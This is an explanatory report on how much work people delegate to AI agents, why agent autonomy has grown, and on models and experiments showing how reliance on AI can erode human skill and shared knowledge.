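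In early 2026, software still made up nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's API, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Anthropic says other fields may not follow the same path. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but checking an agent's legal or medical work can take a lot of expert effort, which may slow the growth of trust. Among Claude Code users outside software, the number in management, sales and law has grown fastest.

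In ordinary chat, people don't seem to be handing over much more work than before. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that people worked with Claude, rather than giving it the whole task, in 52% of work on Claude's website, down from 57% a year earlier. These figures may understate the change, because people may now take whole tasks to an agent instead. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" how people use AI, and adds data from Cowork, the company's agent for office work.

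Outside researchers studied about 250,000 Claude conversations and found that more than half involved delegating consequential tasks, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). One snapshot can't show whether that share is rising.

Personal agents, which handle tasks such as email and shopping, have spread quickly. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* reports Mark Zuckerberg's statement in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* reports that OpenAI opened its rival agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. These figures measure access, not how much work people hand over, because they count someone who tried Muse once the same as someone who lets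 it run their calendar.

### Did better agents cause the increase?

Anthropic points out that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jumps when it released new models. It takes this as a sign that factors besides the models' ability contributed, such as growing trust or product improvements, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

The smooth rise is evidence against the simplest account, in which people give a better model longer jobs as soon as it comes out. But better models may still have mattered, because users need time to discover what a new model can do, and the published curve is a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes. If another tenth of users came to trust a new model each week, its release would produce ten weeks of steady growth.

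Later data from Jellyfish Research does show a temporary jump. With Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. It spiked above 150 minutes soon after people began using Opus 4.7, then settled near 90 by late April. People may have tested the new model on unusually long jobs.

The product around the model has also changed. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists features of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that let agents work in the background, pursue a goal, run on a schedule or have another agent review their work. Such features can lengthen unattended runs even if the model stays the same. A new default for approvals could change millions of sessions at once, even if users trust agents no more than before.

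Employers can raise the figures by telling staff to use agents. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one incentive to inflate the count. But it sells a coding agent, so it has other reasons to encourage its staff to use it. At other companies, usage figures alone don't show whether programmers use agents because they want to or because they were told to.

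*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence that ability matters. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who used autocomplete tools or agents from several companies, including GitHub Copilot, Claude and Codex. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when far fewer people used AI, and compared what the two did next. The tools' effect on coding activity followed the timing of major model launches. This fits the view that people delegate more to agents when the models improve, though the study measured the resulting activity and not the decision to delegate.

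Anthropic's internal data suggests the same. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect this if people gave agents more autonomy as they became more capable, since a more reliable agent needs less intervention. But the staff were also learning to use the agent better, which may explain some of the change.

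Even if better models caused the increase, none of these studies separates the improvement that came from users' traces from improvement that came from other sources, such as more computing power and training in simulated environments. The closest evidence is from Tencent, where the code-completion tool's share of all code rose by about three percentage points while the team trained it on developers' corrections. But the rise was small, there was no comparison group, and accepting a suggested line is a much smaller step than handing over a task.

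A company could settle the question by giving some users an agent trained on traces and others the same agent without that training, then counting the tasks each group delegated over several months. Cursor's A/B test of Composer used much of this design, but the published results don't show whether people went on to delegate more work. Nobody has yet published a reliable figure for how much delegation rises when agent quality improves by 1%, so the strength of this part of the improvement loop is unknown.

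### More code than finished software

Agents raise the amount of code people produce far more than the amount of software they release. Demirer and colleagues estimated how much both grew among developers who adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone.

| Output | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
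| Commits | 2.8 times as much |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times as much |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times as much |
| Releases | 1.3 times as much |

They attribute the narrowing to the human work that remains at each stage. Someone still has to review a pull request and decide when a product is ready, and agents haven't sped up those jobs nearly as much. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution (0.25), which means that more of one input can't easily make up for a lack of another.

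A simplified version of their model shows what that implies. Let X be the code that reaches a stage and H the human effort at that stage, both starting at 1. With equal weights, which are invented here, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code (X) doubles and human effort (H) stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if X grows without limit, output rises by only 26%, because reviewers can't keep up. At that point, more human effort or better review tools would help much more than more code.

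Some of the additional releases also find few users. Demirer and colleagues studied four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the three months after release. A growing share of the apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where an agent's work can be valuable without a public release.

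There is a similar gap at Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). But METR, an independent evaluator, found that autumn that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Globaia. A doubling is a large gain in output, but even 3 times would be far below the increase in code. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

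A post on Redwood Research's blog had anticipated a gap of this kind. It argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because code that is easy to produce is often of very low value. The gap also limits what agents can learn from the extra work. Unreleased code still leaves a record of how the agent wrote it, but customers never use it, so their complaints can't show whether it was any good.

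## Can reliance and loss of skill reinforce each other?

In theory, reliance and loss of skill can reinforce each other. Huang and Vishnoi model a learner who delegates more whenever the AI does better. Depending on where the learner starts, they end up either highly skilled and delegating nothing, or delegating everything and having no skill. Huang and Vishnoi fit the model only to synthetic data, so it shows how such a loop could work but not how common it is.

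Others assert the loop without working it out. Eliav (2026) calls it the "Delegation Feedback Loop" in *The Cognitive Divergence* and presents it as a hypothesis. Eliav estimates that people's capacity to take in text has fallen by almost 90% since 2004, but the estimate depends on assumed reading times and on attention data that levelled off before ending in 2020.

### Skill and delegation as two equations

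In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a learner does many similar tasks, such as fixing bugs, and gets feedback on the results. The learner's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. The learner delegates a share p of the tasks to an AI, which has a fixed skill, θₐ, on the same scale. The loss on each task is (1 − skill)², so it is 0.36 for a learner with a skill of 0.4 and 0.25 for an AI with a skill of 0.5.

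Skill changes at the rate

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The first term in the square brackets represents learning. Learners learn only from the tasks they do alone, a share 1 − p of the total, and they learn less as less remains to master. The second term represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with the amount of skill there is to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor in front of the brackets keeps skill between 0 and 1, and Huang and Vishnoi chose it for mathematical convenience.

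Delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The term in square brackets is the learner's loss minus the AI's, so delegation rises when the AI does better and falls when the learner does better. The parameter κ sets how fast it changes.

If p is fixed, perhaps because an employer sets it, skill always settles at the level where learning balances forgetting:

(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp)

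With Δ at 2, a person who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54, and one who always delegates 10% ends up at 0.82, wherever they start. Forgetting lowers skill in this case, but it doesn't keep people at a low level because they started there.

### Two stable outcomes

The trap appears when p adapts to the learner's skill. A learner who stays worse than the AI delegates more, practices less and falls further behind, while the opposite happens to a learner who becomes better than the AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that there are exactly two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation (θ = 1, p = 0) and zero skill with full delegation (θ = 0, p = 1). Zero skill here means the level of someone who never trained. A more general version of the model allows that level to be above zero.

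Between these outcomes is a balance point where the learner is exactly as good as the AI and learning exactly offsets forgetting:

θ = θₐ, p = (1 − θₐ) ÷ (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

Mathematicians call this a saddle point, because a learner can approach it from some directions but a small push in others sends the learner away permanently. The starting points that lead to the saddle form a boundary line. Learners who start out delegating more than the boundary value for their skill end up with no skill, and those who start out delegating less end up fully skilled. The boundary rises with skill, so an amount of delegation that is safe for an expert can put a beginner at risk.

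### One learner's path

Suppose θₐ is 0.5, Δ is 2 and κ is 3. The saddle is then at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of 0.33. A learner starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. The initial rates of change are

dθ/dt = 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.043

dp/dt = 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.36 − 0.25) = 0.069

Both are positive, so at first the learner gets better while delegating more. Solving the equations step by step gives the path below. The time units are arbitrary and could be months or years.

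| Time | Skill, using AI | Share delegated | Skill, never using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 36% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 55% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 78% | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 96% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 99% | 0.89 |

The learner's skill peaks at about 0.43, shortly before time 2. By then the learner delegates 40% of tasks and begins to lose skill faster than they gain it. The AI is still better than the learner, so delegation keeps rising.

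The learner would have trouble noticing the problem. Using the AI improves results at first, with an average loss of 0.33 instead of 0.36. By about time 0.3, the same person would have done better by never using AI, but the learner can't observe that alternative. The learner's own average loss ends up at 0.25, better than at the start, despite a temporary setback. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the person who never uses AI eventually overtakes any learner who starts out worse than the AI and delegates to it.

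Delegating slightly less at the start changes the outcome. At a skill of 0.4, the boundary is at a delegated share of about 24%. A learner who starts at 20% matches the AI's skill around time 2, while still delegating only a quarter of tasks, and then needs the AI less and less.

### What a better AI changes

Raising the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the saddle from (0.5, 0.33) to (0.8, 0.11). Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more skilled AI lowers the boundary or leaves it unchanged at every level of human skill. More starting points therefore lead to the low-skill outcome.

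At a skill of 0.7, a person slides towards full delegation if they delegate more than a certain share of tasks. That share is above 33% with the weaker AI and at most 11% with the stronger one, so someone who delegates 15% slides only with the stronger AI. With a perfect AI, everyone who delegates anything ends up delegating everything. The short-term benefits also tend to last longer with a better AI, because a person working alone takes longer to overtake it.

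These results come from a very simple model, but they don't depend on its exact form. Huang and Vishnoi added random noise to the delegation decision, gave the learner two skills instead of one, and tried other formulas for loss. The two outcomes and the boundary between them remained in all these versions, though they showed this mostly through simulations rather than proofs.

### Joining the two loops

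Joining this dependence loop to the improvement loop requires an AI whose skill can change. In an appendix, Huang and Vishnoi let it rise according to

dθₐ/dt = ρθₐ(1 − θₐ)

where ρ is the speed of improvement. The boundary then moves while the learner is still learning, and it can overtake someone who was on the safe side. But the AI improves at the same speed whether people delegate everything to it or nothing.

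A small change would join the loops. It is an inference from the model and not part of the paper:

dθₐ/dt = (ρ + cP) × θₐ(1 − θₐ)

P is the average share of work that all users delegate, and c measures how much their traces improve the agent. One person's delegation hardly affects P, so each user's chance of keeping a skill depends on how much everyone else delegates.

At time 1.5, the cautious learner who started at 20% has a skill of 0.48 and delegates 24% of tasks. If the AI's maker then releases a version with a skill of 0.6, the boundary at the learner's level falls to about 16%. The learner now delegates more than that and starts to become dependent. If heavy users' traces made the new version possible, their delegation helped cause this. The same release at time 5 would have done no lasting harm, because by then the learner would have had a skill of 0.58 and delegated only 19%.

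How much this matters depends on how large c is relative to ρ. Live training on users' responses produced modest gains for Cursor's Composer, and agents also improve through more computing power and simulated practice. If ρ is much larger than c, better AI still pushes people towards dependence, but their traces contribute little to its improvement. People who refused to let a company train on their work would then do almost nothing to slow the dependence loop.

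The joined loop may also weaken itself. Users can correct an agent only if they know what good work looks like, so the value of their traces might depend on their skill as well as how much they delegate. If that value is skill multiplied by the delegated share, then for the learner in the table it rises from 0.12 at the start to about 0.23 near time 6, and falls to 0.11 by time 10. On this assumption, users teach the agent most when they are partway to dependence. After that, the agent wouldn't get worse, but one source of its improvement would weaken.

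### What could break the dependence loop

The learner in Huang and Vishnoi's model responds only to current results. Someone who cared about future skill might accept worse results now, and the model can include this as a penalty, λ, that the learner mentally adds to each delegated task. With λ at 0.21, the learner delegates no more to an AI with a skill of 0.8 than they would to one with a skill of 0.5 without the penalty, since 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. The boundary therefore moves back up.

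Foresight doesn't always protect people from losing skills, though. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a model by Caosun and Aral in which decision-makers look ahead and still rationally choose a path that leads to lasting skill loss. Caosun and Aral call the harmful version an "augmentation trap", which, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), leaves workers worse off over their lifetimes than they would be without AI. The trap arises when whoever decides how much to use AI plans over a shorter period than the worker, or when a firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker. A manager who expects to move on in two years may meet both conditions.

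Huang and Vishnoi also consider learners who reduce their reliance on the AI faster when they see evidence that they outperform it. This helps some people who are already better than the AI, but it would not help the learner in the table, whose skill never reaches the AI's. They also study a penalty for AI-generated work that a teacher detects. Even if the teacher detected all of it, learners would still delegate as much to an AI with a skill of 0.8 as they would to one with a skill of 0.55 without the penalty. Such a penalty is reasonable in a classroom but makes little sense in a company that wants its staff to use agents.

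Another assumption is that people learn nothing from work they delegate, but a programmer who reads an agent's code closely may pick up a technique. Huang and Vishnoi add this learning as a term of strength β that pulls a person's skill towards the AI's level, θₐ. In the low-skill outcome, skill then settles at βθₐ ÷ (β + Δ) instead of zero. With β at 1 and Δ at 2, this is 0.17 for an AI at 0.5 and 0.27 for an AI at 0.8. Learning from the AI therefore reduces the loss of skill but does not prevent it, and it can lower the skill of people who are better than the AI.

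People can also practice deliberately. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that systems for assigning work should track junior employees' progress and give them tasks just beyond what they can do. Singh and colleagues note that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI. The amount of practice people need depends on how quickly they forget. Under the formula for fixed delegation, someone who does 10% of tasks themselves ends up with a skill of 0.05 if Δ is 2, but 0.53 if Δ is 0.1.

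Nobody has a reliable estimate of Δ for work with AI agents. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews surveys that link heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking, but notes that they do not establish a decline in skill. Weaker skill could also lead to heavier use. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people who are worse than the AI delegate more over time because they are worse, so a survey could find the same pattern even if nobody had lost any skill.

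Huang and Vishnoi suggest a better test: give people occasional, randomly chosen tasks without AI and track their skill and delegation over time. The tasks must be random because people may keep the easy ones for themselves, which would make their unaided work look too good. The theory would be weakened if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled. Experiments on working without AI have tested parts of the theory, but over much shorter periods than it describes.

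### Skills that delegation can build

In the model, delegation gives the learner only finished tasks and, in one version, some of the AI's skill. Real people may use the time they save to learn something else. Heydari treats human capability as several skills, including doing the work, overseeing it and deciding which problem to solve, which can improve or decline separately. A programmer might be right to stop writing login code, and might become better at designing whole systems as a result.

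Such differences can exist between people with the same overall accuracy. In one of Heydari's examples, people with two different histories of practice are right 68% of the time without help, but they differ in how many of the AI's mistakes they can catch. The best way to divide the work therefore differs too, which a test of unaided skill would not show.

Heydari also simulates an organization in which review improves both people and AI. Each job has three stages, all of which must be right, and one expert review is available per period. A review gives the expert a 25% chance of moving up a skill level, and a successful correction gives the AI an 80% chance of doing so. Assigning reviews according to how the experts' and AIs' skills have developed produces 29.2 successful jobs, compared with 26.3 when the stage is picked at random. Both figures include a deduction for reviewing and count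 later jobs slightly less. Reviewing the stage with the weakest AI, and breaking ties by choosing the one with the best expert, does almost as well as assigning reviews by skill development.

When Heydari switches off the experts' learning, the advantage over the best schedule fixed in advance falls from 2.5 jobs to 1.0. The two kinds of learning therefore support each other, which is the opposite of the joined loop above. The simulation shows that corrections can improve an agent without people losing skill, provided the people stay involved. But it can't show that review prevents dependence, because the people in it never forget.

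These benefits may go mainly to people who can already judge the work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), by Huang and Vishnoi with Wenyang Xiao, models a single decision about how much to delegate and how carefully to check. In the model, workers who evaluate output well gain most from AI. Others can rationally delegate so much that the quality of their work falls from their employer's point of view. A small difference in ability can determine whether someone checks the agent's work or accepts it unchecked.

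### When a whole community learns less

Even if every individual makes a sensible choice, a profession could lose knowledge that its members share. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a community whose members need both general and specific knowledge, as a doctor needs to understand both a disease and a particular patient. People work mainly to solve their own cases, but their effort also adds a little to the shared general knowledge. For instance, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post an explanation online.

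Agents give advice on the specific case, so people make less effort and less general knowledge accumulates. The stock of general knowledge shrinks even if nobody forgets anything, because the world changes and too few people are learning about it.

The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X. If this period's effort adds E, and the world changes by an amount Σ², then

next period's X = 1 ÷ [Σ² + 1 ÷ (X + E)]

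Suppose general knowledge X is 1 and Σ² is 0.25 (invented numbers). If E is 0.33, X stays at 1. If people make less effort and E falls to 0.1, X falls to 0.86. Specific knowledge is worth less to people with less general knowledge, so they then have even less reason to make an effort.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When general knowledge, X, is already scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter of its previous level. With an elasticity of 2, people's effort falls to half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge shrinks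 further.

If the elasticity is below 4, better agents reduce general knowledge but don't create a trap. If it is above 4, the community has a tipping point, and sufficiently accurate agents make collapse inevitable. In both cases, more accurate advice eventually makes people worse off, because each improvement helps less while the loss of general knowledge hurts more.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured this elasticity, although the main result depends on it. A value above 4 would mean that effort responds very strongly. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves note that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less elastic, so their most alarming result seems least likely to apply to licensed professions.

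The basic model also assumes that AI produces no general knowledge of its own. This is already false in fields such as mathematics, where software can check an AI's results. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add general knowledge, knowledge no longer collapses completely, but better agents still leave the community with less than it would otherwise have. The original assumption fits best where checking an answer is slow or expensive.

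A programmer who once would have posted an explanation online may now fix the bug with an agent, and the agent's maker gets a trace of the fix. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on the programming site Stack Overflow, but some of that knowledge may have moved into company logs. In the model, better pooling of what people learn always helps, and general knowledge need not run out if AI improves pooling fast enough as its advice improves. Training agents on traces is a kind of pooling, though the result belongs to the company rather than the community.

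Pooling knowledge through an AI has its own risks. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that an AI that updates too quickly on what people believe can't reliably improve their learning across different settings, though separate AIs trained on local or specialized data can. The paper's threshold for updating too quickly doesn't translate into hours, so it doesn't show whether Cursor's five-hour cycle is too fast.

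To remedy the original problem, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar suggest making agents' advice less accurate. In the worst case, a regulator would withhold the advice until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible, and patients seem unlikely to accept worse medical advice for the sake of future doctors' knowledge. Both papers favor better ways of sharing what people learn.

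### When low skill is a loss

The low-skill outcome is bad in Huang and Vishnoi's model partly because they assume that a person who works alone eventually reaches perfect skill, and so beats any imperfect AI. Many people would never get that far. Suppose someone's skill can't rise above 0.7 and the AI's is 0.8. Even after enough practice to reach 0.7, the person loses 0.09 per task while the AI loses 0.04, so full delegation gives better results for as long as the AI keeps working.

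A person's skill can still matter when the AI stops working. Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). When the AI is more capable, people give up more by practicing, because their own work compares less well with the AI's. They are also less likely to need their skill if the AI is more reliable.

An example that combines the two models, using invented numbers, shows when practice is worthwhile. The AI completes 0.8 of a task when it works and nothing when it fails. A practiced worker completes 0.7, and one who has delegated everything completes nothing. With Δ at 2, the worker has to do 82% of tasks by hand to stay at 0.7, which lowers output by about 0.08 per task when the AI works. Staying in practice is then worthwhile only if the AI fails on more than about one task in ten.

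The break-even failure rate drops to 1.2% if the tasks on which the AI fails are worth ten times as much as the others. It drops to 2.6% if people forget slowly (a Δ of 0.1), because they then need to do only 19% of tasks by hand. A hospital should therefore keep more skill in reserve than a company that uses agents to write advertisements, even if both have the same agent.

Singh and colleagues assume that people build skill best with a system that mostly works but sometimes fails. Under this assumption, a firm may involve its workers most when the system is moderately reliable, because workers have nothing to stay ready for if it never fails and it is barely worth using if it often does.

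A loss of skill can stay hidden until something unusual happens. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a loss of resilience, in which people handle routine tasks well but get worse at harder or unfamiliar ones. *The Capability Transfer* adds that a firm can't detect the problem from its output or its wage bill, since AI improves both in the short run whether or not people are still learning. It recommends periodically testing groups of staff without AI.

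The person who chooses to delegate isn't always the one harmed by it. Workers can take a general skill to another employer, so a firm that pays for practice may not get the full benefit. Singh and colleagues show that if workers give little thought to what a job teaches them, competing firms provide less practice than a single firm would. If workers do consider it, firms may offer more practice to attract them, but mainly to those who are already nearly as good as the AI. The least skilled may then get less practice, and in Huang and Vishnoi's model they are the most at risk of losing what skill they have.

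## What do experiments show about working without AI?

People who have just used AI to get answers usually do worse on the next few problems than people who worked through everything themselves. People learning a new skill also tend to learn less when the AI does the work for them. The evidence that AI erodes skills people already have is weaker. One study of experienced doctors found a decline, but two others did not. Customer-support workers kept some of their gains from an AI tool even when it stopped working.

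People can produce less when the AI is taken away without having lost any skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) separates the "tool-removal cost", how much worse people do today without the tool, from the effect of past use on what they can do later. If a programmer fixes two bugs a day by hand and ten with an agent, an outage cuts their output by 80%, even though they are as good at fixing bugs as they ever were.

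To detect lost skill, researchers have to compare a programmer's unaided work with their own earlier unaided work, or with that of similar people who never used the agent. The two comparisons can give different results. If someone using AI improves from 50% to 60% on an unaided test while someone practicing by hand improves from 50% to 70%, the AI user has learned less but hasn't lost any skill. Most experiments only compare AI users with people who didn't use it.

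### Performance just after losing the AI

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group could use a GPT-5 chat assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the control group.

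The true gap is probably smaller than that. Liu and colleagues dropped people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the AI group, whose members could pass by copying answers. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the AI. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), which is the more trustworthy estimate.

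The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. After exclusions, 168 people answered five questions with or without the assistant and then three more alone. The AI group got 76% of the last three right and the control group 89%, a difference of about 0.4 questions per person.

Part of the effect on fractions could come from practice, because the control group had done more problems by hand. But five reading questions are unlikely to make anyone a much better reader, so the third result points more towards effort. People could skip any question, and the AI group skipped 8% of the final reading questions, compared with 1% in the control group. Liu and colleagues also counted an answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the text by then. In the first fraction experiment, the AI group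 skipped 20% and the control group 11%. In the second, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder than before, but they didn't test this explanation. Their participants also had little reason to persist, since skipping carried no penalty and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. People with more at stake, such as a nurse calculating a dose, would presumably try harder.

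How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so these groups may have differed in other ways. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used it at all, yet they solved 89%. They had done the same work by hand as the control group, so the AI can't explain why they did better. They were probably more capable or more motivated, even though the groups' scores on the easy test at the start did not differ significantly.

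### Learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on programmers. The 52 participants used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, and a random half had a chat assistant that could produce the complete code on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

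The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (The paper and Anthropic's summary of it give the gap as 17.) The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors while working and probably learned from having to resolve them alone. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so the company published a result unfavorable to its own products.

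Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
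| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who handed all the work to the assistant finished soonest and learned little. Those who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer and scored 26 points higher. The groups are tiny, and people who want to understand a library may learn more about it whatever tools they have, so the table can't show that asking about concepts would have helped the others learn more. Still, some people used the assistant and learned about as much as the control group.

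Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closer to testing this by varying how many points participants lost for getting help. They gave 124 people logic puzzles, each worth one point, that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right and revealed the position of one object per request. The researchers randomly assigned participants to have no access to it, lose 0.1 points per request or lose 0.18.

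All three groups got better at the puzzles. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 with expensive AI and by 1.32 with cheap AI. Easy help that slows learning would produce this order, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the cheap-AI and no-AI groups passed only a lenient statistical test, and the groups were equally accurate at the end, though the cheap-AI group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-AI group took 92.

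Wu and colleagues also found that, in the last phase, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who never asked. This comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of AI, because people who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask. The 75 people who never asked include all 42 who had no AI available and 33 who had it but did not use it.

After Wu and colleagues accounted for starting ability, the number of requests people made did not predict how much they improved. The share of time they spent thinking before asking did, though only just. This is again a correlation, because nobody was assigned to think for longer. Scores with AI were also a poor guide to how well people would do without it. A forecast based on everyone's results in the middle phase overestimated how well the AI users would later do alone and underestimated the others.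 An employer who judges staff by their work with AI could likewise misjudge what they can do without it.

In schools, the design of an AI product can make a large difference to how well students later work without it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practiced mathematics. According to Trattner's account, these students did better than a control group without AI during practice, but worse when they had to work alone. Another version, which tutored students through a problem step by step, largely removed the harm. This is stronger evidence than the usage patterns in the other studies, because the researchers decided which kind of help students got. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't depend on students resisting the temptation to ask for the answer.

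Some evidence covers longer periods. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses in undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues that followed 26,811 secondary students in China for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose, but their scores in closed-book exams and entrance exams fell. The students chose when to start, so the result depends on whether the researchers properly accounted for whatever else changed at the same time. AI use also doesn't always harm later performance. Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people make a series of decisions, and their later unaided decisions were neither better nor worse.

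### Customer-support workers who kept their gains

The best evidence against a general loss of skill comes from a workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). It examined customer-support workers whose employer introduced a tool that suggested replies during customer chats. Productivity rose by 14 to 15% on average and by 34% among novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

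During outages, when the tool stopped making suggestions, workers who had been using it still dealt with customers faster than they had before it arrived. If they had only been copying suggestions, they should have slowed to their old speed. Outages are a fairly good test because workers can't choose when they happen or save the easy customers for them. The result fits the version of Huang and Vishnoi's model in which people absorb some of the AI's skill.

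These workers used AI differently from the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A support worker reads each suggestion, decides whether to use it and sees how the customer reacts. The tool had learned from the best workers' conversations, so novices in effect spent all day seeing how an expert would handle their cases. Workers would get none of this from an agent that dealt with the customer from start to finish. The finding is therefore encouraging for assistants that advise people, but gives little reason to expect the same benefit from agents that work alone.

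The kind of work also matters. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background did much better at data science with AI, but the improvement vanished when they no longer had it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an "exoskeleton". Unlike the support workers, who were getting better at a job they already did every day, the consultants had never had the skill that the AI gave them, and they didn't gain it by using the AI.

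### Skills that experts already have

The best-known evidence of people losing a skill they already had, rather than learning less than they might have, comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

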